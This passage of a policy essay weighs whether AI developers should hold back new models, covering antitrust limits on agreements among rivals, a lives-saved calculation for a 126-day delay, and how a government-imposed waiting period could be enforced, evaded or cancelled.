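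Companies can't just agree among themselves to wait, because American competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell. A safety motive may not make such an agreement legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. There is good reason to be suspicious of agreements between rivals. In 1969 the government sued the big American carmakers for allegedly agreeing to hold back pollution controls, and the carmakers settled without admitting it.

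Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. A law requiring each company to wait would avoid this problem because the companies would not need an agreement. They may lawfully lobby for such a law together. Alternatively, the Defense Production Act gives companies a defence against competition claims when they follow a voluntary agreement that the government has approved. Medical suppliers used such an agreement during the Covid-19 pandemic.

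Waiting also delays benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within a decade. If a future model would cure a disease that kills a million people a year, about 345,000 people would die because of a 126-day delay. But if the delay lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing eight billion people by 0.005 percentage points, it would save an expected 400,000 lives. Waiting would therefore save lives overall if it made AI even slightly safer, but a delay that did not improve safety would only add deaths.

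### Shared rules and the five tests

Regulators can easily see whether a company has released a model without approval, but they can detect a breach of the research waiting period only if evaluators have access to the company's internal records.

A common rule is worth up to $400 million to the developer in the example, twice its shortfall. That is enough to cover the shortfall from any delay the rule requires, provided rivals not bound by the rule account for less than half the threat to the developer's lead. The rule does not help a developer that wants to wait longer than it requires.

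The US government has a reason to protect third parties, and a shared waiting period costs it little beyond the salaries of inspectors and reviewers. But the government also wants American companies to stay ahead of China, and may relax the rule when that seems more urgent.

The benefit of a shared waiting period would arrive immediately, because rivals would be waiting at the same time. No American law currently imposes one, so a developer deciding whether to hold back a model this winter can't count on that benefit.

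Companies could evade a shared rule by splitting up improvements or relabelling research as safety work. Officials could also cancel the rule. They imposed and lifted the Fable 5 controls within 18 days, without a vote in Congress. A developer that had waited because it believed its rivals had to wait too would have little remedy if officials then exempted one of them. Congress could reduce that risk by setting a minimum wait in law and letting the agency lengthen it for everyone, but never shorten it for one company.
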